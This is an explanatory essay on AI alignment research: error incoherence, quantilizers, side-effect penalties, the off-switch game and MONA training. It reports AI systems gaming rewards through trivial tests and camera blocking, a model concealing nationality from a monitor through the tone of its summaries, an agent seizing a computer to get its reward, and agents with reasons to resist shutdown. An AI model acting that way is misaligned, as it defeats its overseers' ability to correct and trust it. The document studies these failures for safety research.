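A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. To separate the two, the researchers generally asked a model the same question at least 30 times. *Error-incoherence* is their term for the share of error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

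The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

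In the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a simple optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target faster than they learned to keep heading for it over many steps.

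Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways closer to industrial accidents than to the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. This would weaken the picture of an agent that pursues one goal ever better, since real systems might become much more skilled without becoming equally single-minded. It would also make long harmful plans harder to complete. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time.

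But the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model's answers vary less. If a larger model reduces bias² from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, the variance share rises from 40% to 67%.

Bias doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal either. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question may just have learned the wrong fact.

An agent with a steady goal can also have variance in its errors. In the original worked example, the agent's goal was always a high proxy score, and it chose plan B whenever it found that plan. If A counts as an error of 0 and B as an error of 1, and *p* is the chance of finding B, then bias² is *p*², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*. The variance share is therefore 1 − *p*.

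| | Chance of finding B | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Stronger agent | 90% | 10% |

By this measure, the weaker agent is almost entirely incoherent and the stronger one mostly coherent, even though they have the same goal. Rare harmful acts count mainly as variance. These include Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions, even though Anthropic interprets them as efforts to finish the assigned task.

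The researchers also believed that the training objective was not meaningfully wrong for these tasks. Hägele and colleagues worry that if an objective is badly specified, that flaw would come to cause most of the error as other errors shrink. Their experiments don't test this case, which is the one that matters for a faulty proxy. The experiments also used models from 2025, so the trends may differ in current systems.

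Variance can also shrink. In experiments that averaged several of a model's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging rarely works for actions in the real world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. But an agent that learned to notice and correct its own mistakes could follow a long plan more reliably, whether the plan was helpful or harmful.

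## Goals and limits that stay safe as competence grows

In the worked example, an agent that became better at searching found plan B and harmed people. Forbidding plan B works if B is the only bad plan, but B may have a thousand harmful variants, with scores spread evenly between 10 and 12. Each time the developer forbids the best remaining variant, the agent takes the next one and loses about 0.002 points. A weak agent that can find only 20 of the variants will seem safe after 20 prohibitions, but it will start using the other 980 once it can find them.

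### Forbidding bad plans one at a time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The Arbital article of that name illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, a new drug that the penalties don't cover, paying people to administer heroin, and advertising heroin. Between patches it seems to behave well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for anyone to edit its goal.

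The argument holds only if the agent searches for whatever best serves its goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives, and the developers cannot define exactly what they value in that setting. A ban on playing in the center works in tic-tac-toe because anyone can check all nine squares for a substitute.

In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximizing a goal with a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", but he doubts that reasonable people would build such a system. Some developers do something close to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that people currently deal with most reward hacking by noticing bad behavior and changing the reward so that it no longer favors that behavior.

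Arbital recommends the reverse, a list of the kinds of plans that people have actively approved, with all others forbidden. Greater competence doesn't weaken this list, because any new kind of plan is forbidden until someone adds it. But the list also forbids good new plans, such as fixing the product so that customers want to stay.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing a score in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might choose and how often they would choose each one. It ranks these plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, where plans the person would choose more often are proportionally more likely to be picked. With *q* = 1 it imitates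 the person, and as *q* approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring plan the person might ever choose.

Picking from the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as it was before:

*P*(plan) ≤ *P*₀(plan) / *q*

Here *P*₀ is the plan's probability under the base distribution. If the base behavior causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if every disastrous plan has a top score, and nobody has to know which plans are disastrous. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on expected cost does better.

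This safety comes with a lower score. In the table, scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan's value is its score, minus 10,000 points if it causes a disaster. The last two columns assume the worst case, in which all the disastrous plans rank at the top.

| The agent picks from | Average score | Risk of disaster | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
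| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |

Each tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the risk by ten but, after the first row, adds less than a point to the score. A designer who doesn't know the base risk or how much harm a disaster would do can't tell how far to cut *q*.

The guarantee is much weaker when the agent makes a series of choices. If a disaster takes three steps, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution, all three occur together once in a million times. But an agent that picks each step from the top 1% will take all three every time if those steps score highest. Even if each decision carries only a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

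The agent can restore the original bound by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, but it then loses most of its advantage. Over 100 independent steps, choosing each step from its top 1% gains about 267 points in total, while choosing the whole plan from the top 1% of plans gains about 27.

The bound already assumes the worst ranking of plans, so it still holds if the agent gets better at ranking them. However, the bound can be undermined if the agent gets better at carrying plans out. If people usually fail when they attempt some plan, the base distribution may look safe, but the same plan could be disastrous when a more capable agent attempts it. The base risk therefore has to reflect what happens when this agent carries out the plans.

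The base distribution can also become less safe as people's habits change. One objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a safe assumption in 2015, but handing a task to another AI agent is now ordinary behavior.

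Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, designers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned and fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human games, had better true scores than the ordinary learner in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the human games only in the hopping game, where it imitated the top 1%. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

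Carey proved that quantilizers give the best guarantee if the proxy can overstate a plan's worth but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. The pinball game met the condition for quantilizers, but they still did slightly worse there, possibly because they had too little data. The top 1% of the game's 380 recorded games is about four games.

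Best-of-*n* sampling, already used with language models, works similarly. A reply can be chosen only if the model writes it in one of *n* attempts, so when *n* is 100, a one-in-a-million reply is chosen at most about once in ten thousand rounds. This limits rare disasters, but mildly bad replies can still become up to 100 times as common. Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which true quality peaked and then fell, show that the limit may do little to prevent ordinary failures.

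Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues likewise shows that some limited degree of optimization can help where full optimization would be catastrophic. A more recent way to limit optimization restricts the direction in which training can change a model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of these changes shifted much more in runs where models learned to hack the reward than in clean runs. They therefore confined each update to directions taken from a clean run. On mathematical problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's real performance. The delay is useful if developers stop training in time, but it doesn't show that the restriction would still work with longer training or a more capable model.

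### Penalizing side effects

A designer can leave the agent free to optimize but penalize it for changing the world in ways the task doesn't require. Such changes are hard to measure without listing everything people care about.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for each possible state of the world that its action makes harder to reach than it would otherwise have been. Smashing a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole. Moving the vase incurs a small penalty because the agent can move it back.

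In *attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random. It pays for any change in its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

Penalized reward = task reward − λ × average change in ability

This penalty applies whether the agent's ability falls or rises, so it discourages gaining power as well as breaking things. If the archive agent took over a hospital's computers, it could pursue almost any auxiliary goal better, and the penalty would apply to that gain. Relative reachability would penalize it only for making states harder to reach.

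Suppose plan A scores 10 and changes the agent's ability by 1 point on average, while plan B scores 12 and changes it by 40. If λ is 0.1, plan A is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 to the agent and plan B is worth 12 − 4 = 8, so the agent chooses A. But if plan B scored 20, it would be worth 16 and the agent would choose it. Raising λ to 1 would prevent this, but if λ is too high, the agent does nothing.

Some choices of comparison give the agent bad incentives. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it compares the world with what would have happed had it never acted, it may undo the good it has done. In a standard example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent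 had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, when the vase is already safe.

Stuart Armstrong has described a loophole that depends more directly on competence. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. An agent competent enough to build a helper could design it to pursue the task without restraint and also hold the agent back, so that the agent's own abilities appear unchanged.

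Greater competence therefore makes these penalties more effective in one way and less effective in another. A better agent can estimate more accurately what its actions would make impossible, so it avoids more accidental damage. But it can also find more ways to keep the measured change small while the real change is large. The penalty is a proxy for harm, and optimizing against it has the same problems as optimizing any other proxy.

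The published experiments mostly use small simulated worlds, such as grids, though later work by Turner and colleagues used larger worlds based on the Game of Life. No well-known experiment has applied either penalty to a language model. The closest practical example is the training Anthropic gave Mythos Preview after its early incidents, but it penalizes kinds of behavior that people have identified and doesn't measure side effects in general.

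### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent may accept correction because its goal gives it a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this possibility with a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

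Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good, she allows it only when it is, so proposing it to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves its off switch alone because her decision gives it information about its own goal.

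The robot's reason to let the person decide disappears as it becomes sure whether the action is good. If the probability *p* that the action is good is at least one half, the robot gains 10(1 − *p*) by letting the person decide instead of acting at once. At *p* = 0.99, it gains only 0.1.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, proposing the action is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1). The robot therefore defers only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The table shows the result for a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

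| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of letting the person decide | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defers |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

Yudkowsky calls the general objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to let them correct it. A defender can reply that a robot that is right 99% of the time should overrule a person who is right 95% of the time, and that the person would be better off for it. This is correct if the robot's confidence is justified.

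Its confidence may not be justified, because the robot can only learn which of the goals it considers best fits the evidence. For example, a content feed might consider only mixtures of revenue and engagement as possible goals, leaving out community well-being. More evidence would make it more certain of the best mixture, and it would treat a user's attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Ryan Carey demonstrated failures of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, where a programmer's error in describing the possible rewards removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command.

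Greater competence weakens this safeguard because a faster learner becomes confident sooner. Greater competence also makes that confidence more accurate when the true goal is among those the agent considers. A designer could make some uncertainty permanent, but the agent would then keep asking questions it could already answer.

Marklund and colleagues think that learning preferences during operation might reduce risk without limiting capability. People could correct the agent as they watch it work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This would help with failures that a designer can't foresee, since the agent could ask about a strange plan when it found one. But Marklund and colleagues offer no theorem showing when this would prevent a catastrophe, and the agent has to recognize that it should ask about the plan. If each question took even a little time, the robot in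 the table would stop asking before its confidence reached 95%.

Language models ask for clarification and approval, but developers train them to do so in many ways, so the habit doesn't show that a model defers because it is uncertain about its goal. The off-switch game remains mainly a theoretical result. Researchers could test it by making a model more confident about what its user wants, with its other instructions unchanged, and seeing whether it becomes less willing to stop.

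### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

All the designs so far leave the agent with a reason to care about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), changes how training rewards the agent for later results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. The agent can therefore learn to take a step that earns nothing now because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if nobody understands why. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, in which an overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task:

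Ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand. The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, while the program scores 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. At the test-writing step, MONA uses only the score for the tests, which is 0.9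 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer easy ones.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores, and models trained with either method tried writing trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

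In the second task, the model summarized a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality gave the right answer every time, while cash flow gave it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's decisions got much worse, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

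The monitor's penalty on open mentions of nationality may have had little to do with the model's concealment, although switching to a hidden channel when open mentions are blocked looks like a nearest unblocked strategy. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged open mentions, and the model still used the hidden channel. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

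A third experiment used a small simulated grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01, so the second box raises the total score unless it takes 100 or more extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates in the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

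| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Perfect approval is unrealistic, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed credit for more of its later rewards to do the task well, and that credit also made it more likely to block the camera. But even with very noisy approval, they could find an amount of credit at which the agent did the task well and never blocked the camera.

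Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned estimate of whether each step would lead to intended behavior or to a hack. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either, so the result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

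The protection also fails if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on how well a second, fixed model made decisions from it. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone. Consulting better forecasters could cause the same problem, because they might notice the hidden signal, expect a good result and recommend approval without saying why.

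MONA doesn't address single-step tricks. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also doesn't remove goals that the model acquired elsewhere, and it gives up good plans that no overseer would understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and made a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder. Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA for the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

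That judgment is harder to defend for the agents of 2026. In OpenAI's training task with the timestamp, an agent took control of a computer and received its reward. Under MONA, an overseer would have judged the attempt to take control when the agent made it, and the later success would not have added to the reward for that step. However, both language-model experiments with MONA had only two steps, and nobody appears to have published a test on an agent that works for hours.

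Greater skill at long plans has little effect on this safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, its training objective gives it no reason to influence later states or rewards. But it still has a reason to influence the approval it gets now, so greater skill at persuasion weakens the safeguard. A more capable agent can also do more in one step, such as writing a whole program instead of a line. The overseer then has to divide the work into smaller steps, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small these would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.
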